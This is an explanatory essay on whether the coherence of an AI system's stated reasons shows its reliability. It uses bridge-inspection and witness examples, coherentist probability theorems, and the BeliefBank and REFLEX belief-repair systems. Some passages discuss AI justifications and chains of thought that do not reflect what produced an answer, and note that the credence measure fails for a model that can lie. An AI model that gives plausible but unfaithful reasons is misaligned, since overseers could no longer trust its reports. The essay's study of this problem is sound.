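# Coherence of an AI system's stated justifications as a test of epistemic reliability

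## What does it mean to judge an AI system by whether its reasons hold together?

An AI system's justification is the set of reasons it states for an answer. When nobody can check the answer itself, one proposal is to check whether the reasons are consistent with one another, support one another, and fit with the system's other answers. The proposal borrows from an older theory in philosophy. Whether it works is partly a question about probability and partly about how AI systems produce what they write.

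In an invented example, a county asks an AI system about an ageing steel bridge, and the system advises postponing the next inspection by two years. It gives three reasons: the last inspection found no cracks, a new bypass has drawn most of the lorries away, and strain gauges on the main girders have recorded lower loads since the bypass opened. The county can't check this advice directly without carrying out the inspection that the system advises postponing. Waiting wouldn't settle the matter either, because a bridge with a growing crack may also stand for two years. But an engineer can read the reasons and check whether they fit together. Lower loads are what one would expect if the lorries had gone elsewhere, but the engineer would notice a contradiction if a later paragraph said the bypass was due to open next spring.

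### Coherence, reliability and faithfulness

Consistency is the absence of contradiction among a set of statements. Coherence also requires that the statements make one another more probable, as claims of lighter traffic and lower loads do. Reliability is how often a source's answers of a given kind are true, so it is a property of the source rather than of any single piece of text. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons describe what produced the answer.

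These are easily confused, and changing the bridge case shows why they should be kept separate. Suppose the county's request also mentioned a budget shortfall, and that alone led the system to recommend postponing the inspection. The three reasons it gave would still be coherent, but they would have played no part in the recommendation, and a system that recommends postponing inspections whenever money is short will often give bad advice.

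Suppose instead that the system's advice on bridges is right 97 times in 100 because it learned from old records that bridges of certain designs rarely develop faults. Its justification never mentions the design and contradicts itself about whether the bypass has opened. The county would be better off following the advice and ignoring the reasons. Alternatively, the system might actually reason in the contradictory way its justification describes, and arrive at advice that is usually wrong.

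### What an engineer could compare

A consistency check compares a model's statements or answers with one another, without using ground truth, which is the correct answer known independently of the model. The simplest version compares statements within one justification. If one sentence says the bypass has opened and another says it has not, at least one of them is false. The engineer can't learn from the check which one is false, and the advice could still be right for other reasons. The engineer learns less from a pass than from a failure, because false statements can be consistent with one another.

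The engineer can also ask the system related questions and compare the answers. If it gives a 10% chance of a serious fault within one year and a 6% chance within two years, the engineer can tell that it has made a mistake without inspecting the steel. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied this idea to forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The researchers could not verify the forecasts, but they called them unreliable because a large fraction of the questions produced strong violations of consistency.

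Another test compares a stated reason with what the system does later. If lighter traffic is a reason for postponing, the case for postponing should weaken when the lorries come back. So the engineer changes that one fact in the request and asks again. A deliberate change like this is an intervention, and researchers also intervene on a model's written reasons or its internal state. If the advice stays the same, traffic may have played no part in it, or the other two reasons may have been enough without it.

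This last comparison depends on when the reasons appear. Most of these systems are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. A post-hoc explanation gives reasons for an answer the model had already reached. Text written after an answer cannot have produced it, but a chain of thought might have, because each new token depends on the text before it. However, the model's internal state may determine the answer before the first step is written, in which case the chain of thought is also a post-hoc explanation. Experiments are needed to measure how often models leave out what influenced their answers.

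### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers have long argued about whether coherence helps justify beliefs. (They call a belief justified when someone holds it properly, whereas in work on AI a justification is a text that states reasons.) Olsson's (2025) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, presents the coherence theory as an answer to a regress in which every reason for a belief needs a further reason. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by its place in the system rather than by a line of reasons. A. C. Ewing required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the others taken together, a condition that few everyday sets meet. C. I. Lewis required only that the others make it more probable. The bridge reasons fail Ewing's test, since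 a bypass doesn't logically imply lower loads, but they could pass Lewis's. The standard complaint against the theory, called the isolation objection, is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it's unclear why it should be any guide to the world outside them. Two coherent systems of belief can contradict each other, just as an AI system could write a coherent case for postponing the inspection and an equally coherent case for bringing it forward. Most coherentists answer by granting some initial credibility to beliefs close to experience, and formal results in probability theory bear on how much coherence can then add.

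Araujo, Almeida and Nunes (2022), in *Epistemology goes AI*, applied this tradition to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They worried that the more people rely on digital systems to revise their beliefs, the less they can use any independent criterion to judge what those systems produce. They proposed checking whether many outputs from the same input are consistent and coherent as a set, whereas earlier attention had focused on the coherence of a single output. As a trial, they gave GPT-3 an exam question about the coherence and correspondence theories of truth. They collected 90 answers in sets of five, ten and fifteen, at three levels of randomness, and each of the three philosophers graded the answers separately. They knew the answer to the question, so the trial had a ground truth that the intended uses would lack.

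Araujo and colleagues distinguish consistency from coherence by how much information a set of answers gives. Ten nearly identical answers are consistent because they don't contradict each other, but they tell a reader no more than one answer would. The less informative a set is, they argue, the less coherent it is. This differs somewhat from the notion of mutual support in the tradition that comes from Lewis, where witnesses who all tell exactly the same story are a textbook case of high coherence. Still, Araujo and colleagues have a point about machines. Repetition impresses us in court because the witnesses could easily have told different stories, but ten runs of one model share whatever error the model has.

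### Should a language model be coherent at all?

All this assumes that incoherence is a fault in a language model, which is open to doubt. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms of rationality that apply to them, while a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. They argue that whether the norms apply to a language model depends on what its internal states are for.

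The argument starts from the claim that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. A model that has only been through pre-training has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and its internal states function correctly if they help match that text. Because the text contains many contradictions, a demand for coherence would interfere with that function. (People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.) On this view, a pre-trained model has no beliefs and is arational.

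Further training can change that. Developers commonly have people rate a model's outputs and then adjust the model towards higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the internal states are for. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the norm of coherence then applies. This argument has weaknesses, some of which Hofweber and colleagues point out. Raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false, and the argument assumes the disputed premise that a model's internal states represent the world.

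They extend the argument to degrees of belief, or credences. To find a model's credence in a proposition *p*, ask whether *p* is the case, add up the probabilities the model assigns to all the ways of assenting, and do the same for dissenting:

cr(*p*) = assent / (assent + dissent)

When someone asks whether a bridge is sound, a model might give a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to evasive replies. Its credence that the bridge is sound is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. This definition covers only the belief revealed in the model's answers, so it would fail for a model that can lie.

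Why should such numbers obey the rules of probability? The philosopher James Joyce gave an argument from accuracy in 1998. Score credences by adding up the squared gaps between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so that lower is better. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 that the bridge is sound and 0.5 that it is not, which breaks the rule that the two must sum to 1. It scores 0.34 if the bridge is sound and 0.74 if it isn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72, so they do better either way. Joyce proved that every set of credences that breaks the rules has a rival of this kind. The proof doesn't make coherent credences accurate, though. A model with credences of 0.99 and 0.01 is perfectly coherent in this sense, and if the bridge is unsound it scores 1.96, far worse than the incoherent model. (Coherence here means obeying the probability axioms, which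 is a different thing from mutual support.)

Hofweber and colleagues think it is hard to say what has gone wrong when a model contradicts itself, because it may be failing at coherence or succeeding at reproducing contradictory training text. This hardly matters for the county, because at least one of the contradictory statements is wrong in both cases. The same is true of two thermometers that give different temperatures for the same room, even though thermometers are neither rational nor irrational.

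In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson argued that suitably trained language models can be epistemic agents with beliefs that they revise rationally. They trained 60 small models from scratch on texts in an artificial language that only ranks 200 objects. Each model's texts came from 15 simulated authors, who were each consistent but did not fully agree with one another. The trained models were still inconsistent, and some violated more than 15% of the constraints requiring, roughly, that if *a* ranks below *b* and *b* below *c*, then *a* ranks below *c*. The suspected cause is that predicting tokens amounts to taking a vote on each sentence separately. If three authors hold the orders *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, majorities put *a* before *b*, *b* before *c*, and *c* before *a*.

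Self-training helped. Each model wrote texts that started from its own strongest beliefs, then trained on them along with some of the original material, and most measures of coherence improved. When the researchers introduced a fact that contradicted the authors' shared assumptions, only the models that continued self-training absorbed it without becoming inconsistent. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that the models were small, that they used a toy language, and that even the better ones were at most "noisy Bayesian agents". They leave for later work whether such a model's beliefs support one another and whether its credences match a ground truth. Those are the questions that matter to the county, and self-training alone can't be counted on to answer them, because text that a model writes for itself adds no new observations of the world.

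### Reasons that merely sound right

The remaining worry, about faithfulness, predates AI. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey in a shop. Interviewers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it mattered when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by consulting ordinary theories about what would plausibly cause them, rather than by looking inward. These reports are accurate when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

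Not everyone accepts the conclusion. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data when used alongside other data, in a passage that *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objected that the usual reading of the stocking case confuses the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that introspection was only ever meant to capture the process. This may well be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't much help someone predict the next choice, because prediction depends on the causes.

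In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind a model's output. A program trained to imitate human explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but they may not be faithful. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

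Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. As its "explanation", the system highlights random content words in the input when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. A coherent justification could be useful in the same way if right answers tended to come with more coherent reasons than wrong ones. The county could then use coherence as a signal of whether the advice about the bridge was right, without learning why the system gave it. For cases where the system's actual reasons matter, Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful without exception, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

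## Does agreement among statements show that their source is reliable?

Coherence is a useful signal of reliability only if accurate sources tend to produce more coherent statements than inaccurate ones. Philosophers have mostly studied this question using the example of witnesses in court. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story becomes very probable, even though no single report deserves much belief. False witnesses could have told any of a vast number of stories, so they would be very unlikely to all tell the same one by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lewis with inspiring the modern work on coherence and probability, which has since shown how much his argument depends on the witnesses being independent.

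### Ten suspects and two witnesses

Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a robbery, and two witnesses, Ruth and Omar, each name a suspect. A reliable witness always names the guilty person, while an unreliable one picks a name at random and so is right one time in ten. Each witness has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and neither influences the other. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2006) attributes this kind of witness, who either tells the truth or randomizes, to Erik Olsson.

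Ruth names Dale. If she is reliable she is right, and if she is guessing she is right one time in ten, so the probability that Dale is guilty is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55. The probability that she is reliable stays at 0.5, because before anyone knows who did it, a truth-teller and a guesser are equally likely to name Dale.

Then Omar names Dale too. The easiest way to see what this adds is to imagine 400 such robberies and count.

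| Who is reliable | Robberies | Witnesses name the same person | That person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only Ruth | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Only Omar | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 400 | 130 | 121 |

The witnesses agree in 130 robberies and are right in 121 of those, so the probability that Dale is guilty rises to 121/130, or 0.93. Ruth is reliable in 110 of the 130, so the probability that she is reliable rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Agreement is strong evidence here because two witnesses who are guessing rarely name the same person.

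### Copied reports and popular errors

Now suppose that Omar repeats whatever Ruth says. He would have named Dale whether she was reliable or not, so his report adds no evidence, and the probabilities stay at 0.55 for Dale's guilt and 0.5 for Ruth's reliability. Even a suspicion of copying makes their agreement much weaker evidence. If there is an even chance that Omar copied, the match raises the probability of Dale's guilt only to 0.64 and that of Ruth's reliability only to 0.58.

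The argument can also fail without copying. Suppose Ruth and Omar never meet, but unreliable witnesses all repeat the same name from a rumour that has nothing to do with who is guilty. Two unreliable witnesses then always agree, just as two reliable ones do. In the 400 robberies, Ruth and Omar agree 220 times: 100 when both are reliable, 100 when neither is, and 20 when only one is reliable and the rumour happens to be correct. Ruth is reliable in 110 of the 220, so the probability that she is reliable stays at 0.5 after they agree. The probability that Dale is guilty rises slightly, from 0.55 to 0.59, because the name is right if either witness is reliable.

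In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) exclude such cases from their model on the grounds that several sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from one.

The statements in a single AI justification look most like copied reports. The model may write a fourth reason that fits the first only because the first is already on the page. Separate answers from one model are more like the reports of people who have heard the same rumour, since they can share an error that the model learned in training. (Repeated sampling can measure how often this happens.)

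For the county with the ageing bridge, it therefore matters where the claims came from. If the AI system took the traffic figures from a roadside counter and the lower loads from the strain gauges, and reported both correctly, the agreement between two separate instruments is good evidence. If the system wrote that loads had fallen because it had just written that traffic had fallen, the agreement is very weak evidence, even though the justification could be word for word the same.

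People don't seem to weigh agreement this way. *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) reviews studies in which agreement between different witnesses made them more credible, but the consistency of each witness's own story had a larger effect. Yet it is easier for one witness to keep a story consistent than for several witnesses to make their stories agree.

### Can coherence create credibility from nothing?

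Ruth's report alone raised the probability of Dale's guilt from 0.1 to 0.55. Lewis thought that coherence adds support only if individual reports already have some credibility, as Ruth's did. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that if witnesses are independent, enough agreement will make truth-telling the only available explanation, even if no report has any credibility alone.

Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The proof assumes that the reports are conditionally independent, which means that once we fix whether Dale is guilty, learning what Ruth said doesn't change the probability of what Omar will say. It also assumes that each report is worthless alone, so each witness is exactly as likely to name Dale if he is innocent as if he is guilty. Given conditional independence, the probability that both name him is the product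 of the two separate probabilities, so it is also the same whether he is guilty or not. By Bayes' theorem, their agreement then doesn't change the probability that he is guilty. For example, if both witnesses are certainly guessing, each names Dale with probability 0.1 and both name him with probability 0.01, whoever did it, so the probability that he is guilty stays at 0.1.

Huemer later changed his mind about what this shows. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper, he argues that coherentists only need to exclude cases like Omar copying Ruth, which doesn't require conditional independence. It is enough that, once Ruth has named Dale, Omar is more likely to name him too if Dale is guilty than if he isn't. Under this weaker condition, two reports that provide no support separately can support a claim together.

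Huemer's weaker condition also implied that two witnesses who both fail to name Dale provide evidence that he is guilty. Huemer avoids this by redefining a worthless report, so that Ruth's naming Dale leaves the probability of his guilt unchanged if Omar doesn't name him. The revised conditions are consistent, so BonJour's position isn't contradictory. But this only helps someone who knows that the sources depend on each other in this way. An engineer reading a justification has no particular reason to think they do, and Huemer still doesn't find coherentism plausible.

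### Putting a number on coherence

To ask whether more coherence means more truth, one needs a way to say how coherent a set of statements is. Tomoji Shogenji proposed a simple measure in 1999. Divide the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities:

C(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Ruth and Omar both say that Dale is guilty. Before they speak, the probability that both statements are true is the probability that Dale is guilty, 0.1. The product of the statements' separate probabilities is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The Shogenji measure is therefore 0.1/0.01 = 10.

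A value of 1 means that the statements are exactly as likely to be true together as they would be if they were independent. A value below 1 means that they are less likely to be true together than that, and contradictory statements get 0. Schubert and Olsson show that for *n* matching reports of a claim A, the measure is 1/P(A)^(n−1), so it grows when more witnesses agree and when they agree on something less probable. They interpret it as a measure of how striking an agreement is. A rival measure, which Olsson and David Glass proposed independently in 2002, divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives 1 for every case of complete agreement, however many witnesses there are and however specific their story is.

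Neither measure is perfect. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, point out that three statements can support one another in pairs while the Shogenji measure for all three is exactly 1, the value for unrelated statements. Large sets also tend to mix support and tension. When Hartmann and Trpin generated 10,000 random probability distributions over three statements, the groups of statements all showed support or all showed tension in only 2,400 of them. With six statements, this never happened. Real reasons aren't random, but giving a six-part justification a single coherence score will probably require some arbitrary choices.

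### Why more coherence need not mean more truth

Philosophers call a measure of coherence truth-conducive if a more coherent set of statements is always more likely to be true as a whole, other things being equal. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence can't be truth-conducive, because people often make a story more coherent by adding to it. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes them fit, but the three claims are less likely to all be true than the original two.

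As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this argument leaves out the fact that somebody has reported each of these claims, and the reports are evidence. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that once we take the reports into account, a longer and more coherent set of claims can be more probable than the shorter set it extends. So a long justification isn't suspect merely because it makes more claims.

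The later theorems take the reports into account, and their conclusions are harder to avoid. Olsson's theorem, from his 2005 book *Against Coherence*, concerns two witnesses who give the same report, so the robbery can illustrate it. The table compares a match between Ruth and Omar when there are two suspects with a match when there are ten.

| Prior chance that each witness is reliable | Suspects | Shogenji measure | Chance that Dale is guilty after the match | Chance that Ruth is reliable after the match |
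|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

When the witnesses have an even chance of being reliable, the more striking agreement also leads to a higher probability of guilt, 0.93 compared with 0.90. When they are probably guessing, it leads to a lower one, 0.33 compared with 0.60, because poor witnesses can't do much to offset Dale's lower starting probability of one in ten rather than one in two.

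The same argument works against other measures. A measure of coherence looks only at the content of the reports, so it must rank these two cases the same way no matter how likely the witnesses are to be reliable. Olsson proved that, for any measure that gives different scores to different cases of two witnesses agreeing, some probability of reliability makes the less coherent case more probable.

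Bovens and Hartmann reached a similar result by another route. They treat a source like a medical test. Let *x* be the probability of a false positive divided by the probability of a true positive, and call 1 − *x* the source's reliability. For two independent and equally reliable sources, the probability that both reports are true is

*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*²)

where *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the prior probabilities that none, exactly one and both of the statements are false. Take one pair of statements with the values 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, and a rival pair with 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. When reliability is 0.9, the rival pair is more probable, at 0.85 against 0.74. When reliability is 0.5, it is less probable, at 0.29 against 0.35. The reason is that if both statements in a pair are false, both sources must have made a mistake. Good sources rarely do that, so the rival pair's 0.80 hardly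 counts against it. With poor sources, double mistakes are common and the 0.80 counts heavily.

The pairs also differ in how likely they were to be true to begin with, so one might object that the comparison is unfair. Bovens and Hartmann agree that holding this prior probability fixed solves the problem for pairs, but it doesn't for sets of three. They give two such sets, each with a prior probability of 0.05, whose order still reverses. The first ranks higher at a reliability of 0.9 (0.65 against 0.61) and lower at 0.5 (0.15 against 0.17).

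### Which assumption should go?

Critics have challenged nearly all of the theorems' assumptions. Bovens and Hartmann themselves doubt that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. There may be no fact about which set in each of their pairs is more coherent. Meijs and Douven suggest that a coherentist could call two sets equally coherent whenever their order reverses in this way, since truth-conduciveness only concerns sets that differ in coherence. They would say the same about Olsson's matching witnesses. This reply is logically acceptable, but it leaves coherence giving no guidance in cases where the probability of truth varies a great deal, which was Olsson's complaint about this sort of reply.

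A more promising reply specifies what "other things being equal" requires. Meijs and Douven, like Huemer, propose comparing only sets whose individual statements were equally probable beforehand. In the robbery example, this would rule out comparing the case with two suspects to the case with ten, because the prior probability of Dale's guilt is 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample under this condition, but they had no proof that none exists. Jonah Schupbach proposed a different set of conditions under which coherence is truth-conducive. Schubert objected that these were jointly inconsistent, and Schupbach then proved that they could all hold while coherence varied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the danger with all these proposals is that each further thing held fixed brings coherence closer to being truth-conducive by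 definition. The proposals are also hard to use, because two justifications that an engineer wants to compare will seldom consist of equally probable claims.

Meijs and Douven also question the definitions of reliability. One could, for example, define reliability as how often a witness reports a claim when it is true, ignoring false alarms. It was an open question whether the theorems would still hold under that definition. The definition seems unsuitable for AI systems, since a system that asserts everything would count as perfectly reliable.

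Huemer and Gregory Wheeler both reject conditional independence and question the assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the statements. Huemer compares two witnesses who independently assert the same thing with one witness who asserts it twice. The content is the same in both cases, but, as he writes, "You don't get more justification merely by repeating yourself!" He concludes that coherence either doesn't always add justification or depends on more than content.

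This seems right, and it is the reply that matters most for AI systems, but it makes coherence harder to check. Checking a justification for coherence is appealing partly because an engineer can do it by reading the justification, and reading isn't enough if coherence also depends on how the statements came about.

Still, Staffan Angere's computer simulations found that, for almost all the well-known measures of coherence, more coherence went with a higher probability of truth in most cases, but not all. Hartmann and Trpin argue that coherence is probably our best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is missing, as it is for the county. Their measure divides the overlap between statements by the overlap there would be if the statements were unrelated, and they report that it tracks truth better than its rivals. However, they define the statements they study as coming from independent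 and partially reliable sources, which a single language model doesn't provide.

### Coherence as evidence of reliability

In the last column of the robbery table, the match among ten suspects always raises Ruth's reliability more than the match among two. Starting from 0.5, her reliability rises to 0.85 with ten suspects and 0.60 with two. Starting from 0.1, it rises to 0.17 with ten and 0.11 with two. So the Shogenji measure ranks the two matches correctly for reliability, even where it ranks them incorrectly for truth.

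In 2007, Olsson and Schubert called a coherence measure reliability-conducive if more coherence means a higher probability that the witnesses are reliable. They proved that the Shogenji measure and a few others have this property in the simplest case, where the reports match. Schubert then extended the result to two witnesses whose stories only partly overlap. In that case, four measures were reliability-conducive, and all four rank sets in the same order as Shogenji's. Schubert's thesis, *Coherence and Reliability* (2011), concludes that only the Shogenji measure is reliability-conducive in all the special scenarios it examines.

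Agreement among statements does not, in general, show that their source is reliable. Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, proved that no measure of coherence is reliability-conducive in every scenario.

An invented case with three witnesses shows that the order can reverse here too. Each witness makes a different claim with a prior probability of 0.2, and an unreliable witness makes the claim with that same probability whether or not it is true. In the first trial, any two of the claims are unrelated, but all three are true together twice as often as they would be by chance. In the second, any two claims are true together one and a half times as often as they would be by chance, but all three only as often as by chance. If each witness starts with a 0.1 chance of being reliable, the testimony raises that chance slightly more in the second trial (to 0.108) than in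 the first (to 0.101). If each starts with a 0.9 chance, the testimony raises it to 0.94 in the first trial and lowers it to 0.87 in the second. When most witnesses are probably guessing, all three are unlikely to be reliable, so the relations between pairs of claims matter more.

Schubert still thinks that coherence is much more closely connected to reliability than to truth. He and Olsson proved that the Shogenji measure is reliability-conducive when the witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable, which may well be true of many statements from one model. In the robbery, if Ruth and Omar are reliable or unreliable together but guess separately when unreliable, a match raises the chance that they are reliable from 0.5 to 0.91, which is more than when their reliability was independent. But if they repeat the same rumour when unreliable, they will agree either way, and the chance stays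 at 0.5. The problem for a language model is therefore shared errors rather than shared reliability, and anyone arguing from agreement has to show that the model's wrong answers would have differed from one another.

### What a contradiction proves

Contradictions are much simpler. If a source asserts a claim and also its negation, exactly one of the two is true, so the source is right on exactly half of the pair. This doesn't depend on prior probabilities or on whether the statements are independent. If Ruth names Dale and Omar names somebody else, at least one of them is wrong, even if they spent the whole morning together. (In the original robbery, where they guess separately, their disagreement also lowers the chance that Ruth is reliable from 0.5 to 0.33.)

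A contradiction can set an upper limit on how reliable a source is. If 20 of a system's 100 statements form ten contradictory pairs, ten of those 20 are false, so at most 90 of the 100 are true. The limit is higher when each contradiction involves more statements. If Ruth says that Dale arrived before the rain started, that the rain started before the alarm rang, and that the alarm rang before Dale arrived, at least one of her three claims is false, but the other two may be true.

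Only an actual contradiction proves an error. Low coherence is often a good reason to look again, but the penguin example shows that statements can fit together poorly and still all be true. An engineer might be puzzled to read that traffic on the bridge has risen while the strain on its girders has fallen, but both could be true if the county had reinforced the girders in between.

Consistency doesn't guarantee any minimum level of reliability. "Dale did it and the other nine are innocent" is consistent, but so is the same story about each of the other suspects, and nine of the ten stories are false. This is the old objection that many sets of beliefs are coherent but at most one of them can be entirely true. Passing a consistency check counts in a source's favour only to the extent that an unreliable source would probably have failed it. Two witnesses who guess separately will name different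 people nine times out of ten, so agreement is evidence that witnesses aren't guessing separately. But two witnesses who repeat the same rumour will always agree, even when the rumour is false. To find out which pair a language model is more like, someone has to test it on questions with known answers and see how often it passes the check when its answers are wrong.

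## How are a model's stated beliefs checked against each other?

A person can compare a few statements by reading them, but researchers use software to compare hundreds. They ask a model which statements are true, record how the statements are related, and run a program that finds and removes contradictions. They count a model as believing a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true. This definition of belief is minimal, but anyone can test whether a model meets it.

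Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built *BeliefBank*, an early system of this kind, in response to inconsistent answers from question-answering systems. In one exchange, a system agreed that oxygen is colourless, then gave its colour as blue. It next identified the gas that plants produce as oxygen, then gave that gas's colour as green. BeliefBank stores each of a model's answers as a sentence with a label of true or false and a confidence between 0 and 1. It also stores rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", each with a penalty for breaking it.

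### Choosing which belief to drop

A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can all be true together, can show that a set of beliefs is contradictory but not which belief is false. BeliefBank chooses which beliefs to overturn by finding the assignment of true and false with the lowest total penalty, a problem called weighted maximum satisfiability, or weighted MaxSAT. Overturning a belief adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule adds the penalty set for that rule. Some rules are hard, meaning that their penalty is infinite, so any assignment that breaks them is ruled out.

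Suppose a model believes that spiders are rodents (confidence 0.55), that rodents give live birth (0.9) and that spiders do not give live birth (0.7). Under a hard rule, if spiders are rodents and rodents give live birth, then spiders give live birth. The three beliefs can't all be true, so the solver has to drop at least one.

| Belief to drop | Cost | Cost if the model is surer that spiders are rodents |
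|---|---|---|
| Spiders are rodents (false) | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Rodents give live birth (true) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spiders do not give live birth (true) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the original confidences, the solver correctly drops the claim that spiders are rodents. If the model's confidence in that claim is 0.95 instead, the solver drops the true belief that spiders do not give live birth. The beliefs are then consistent, but two of the three are false, compared with one before.

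The solver also adds up the penalties for dropping beliefs, so several weak beliefs can overturn a strong one. Suppose two beliefs, each with a confidence of 0.55, both contradict a third with a confidence of 0.95. Dropping the pair carries a penalty of 1.10 and dropping the third carries a penalty of 0.95, so the solver drops the third. Yet if the confidences were accurate and the errors independent, the third belief would be about 13 times more likely to be true and the pair false than the reverse. Kassner and colleagues rescaled the confidences and tuned the penalties, but the solver still made mistakes like this. Their model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and enough weak rules of this sort led the solver to reverse the correct answer.

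### Rules from people and rules from the model

BeliefBank took its 2,612 rules from existing databases of common knowledge, not from the model, and tested the system on simple facts about 85 animals and plants. The model was good at recognising true facts but also accepted many false ones, including "A poodle is a bathroom." The solver raised consistency to about 95% and raised the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements accepted, from 69.3 to 85.8. Including relevant earlier answers with each new question brought the score to 86.6.

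This is a large gain, but it doesn't show that consistency alone makes beliefs true. People had checked the rules, so the solver added knowledge that the model lacked or hadn't used. The researchers also labelled only some of the facts by hand and inferred the other labels from the same rules, so a system that followed the rules was likely to match the labels.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that gets both its statements and its rules from the model, so people don't need to supply the rules. Given a question such as whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth, REFLEX turns each option into a statement and prompts the model for premises that would imply it. It then asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the statement. It repeats these steps for the premises, and for the negation of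 each statement to bring in reasons against an answer. A final pair of rules requires at least one option to be true and discourages more than one. The resulting belief graph averages over 350 nodes per question. A MaxSAT solver repairs the graph, and REFLEX takes its answer from the repaired version.

The researchers tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using an 11-billion-parameter model. They measured consistency as the share of rules whose conclusions the system believed, counting only rules whose premises it also believed.

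| Test set | Questions | Consistency without and with REFLEX | Accuracy without and with REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0%, 96.1% | 79.4%, 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2%, 95.9% | 74.0%, 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7%, 96.6% | 80.2%, 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, as expected, because the solver's task is to avoid broken rules. Accuracy hardly changed, with a net gain of about five correct answers over all 1,623 questions. The difference from BeliefBank is what one would expect if the earlier gain came mostly from the outside rules, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and different kinds of question. When a model supplies the beliefs, the confidences and the rules, the repair cannot correct an error that all three share.

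Kassner and colleagues also examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had not generated a rule needed to reach the right answer. In another 30%, the solver left false beliefs in place because the model had high confidence in them or the evidence against them was weak. For instance, the model had high confidence that river deltas are a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver overturned its correct judgment that deltas cannot always do so. Bad rules caused about 10% of the failures. One such rule was that if "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement", then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

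### What the graph explains

Kassner and colleagues call REFLEX's explanations faithful, meaning that the repaired graph accurately describes how the model and solver together reached the final answer. They make no claim about the model's internal reasoning.

In that sense the explanations are faithful, because the solver uses the graph to settle the answer. But they are post-hoc as explanations of the model's own first answer, which the model gives by rating each option directly. REFLEX prompts the model separately for reasons supporting every option, including the wrong ones.

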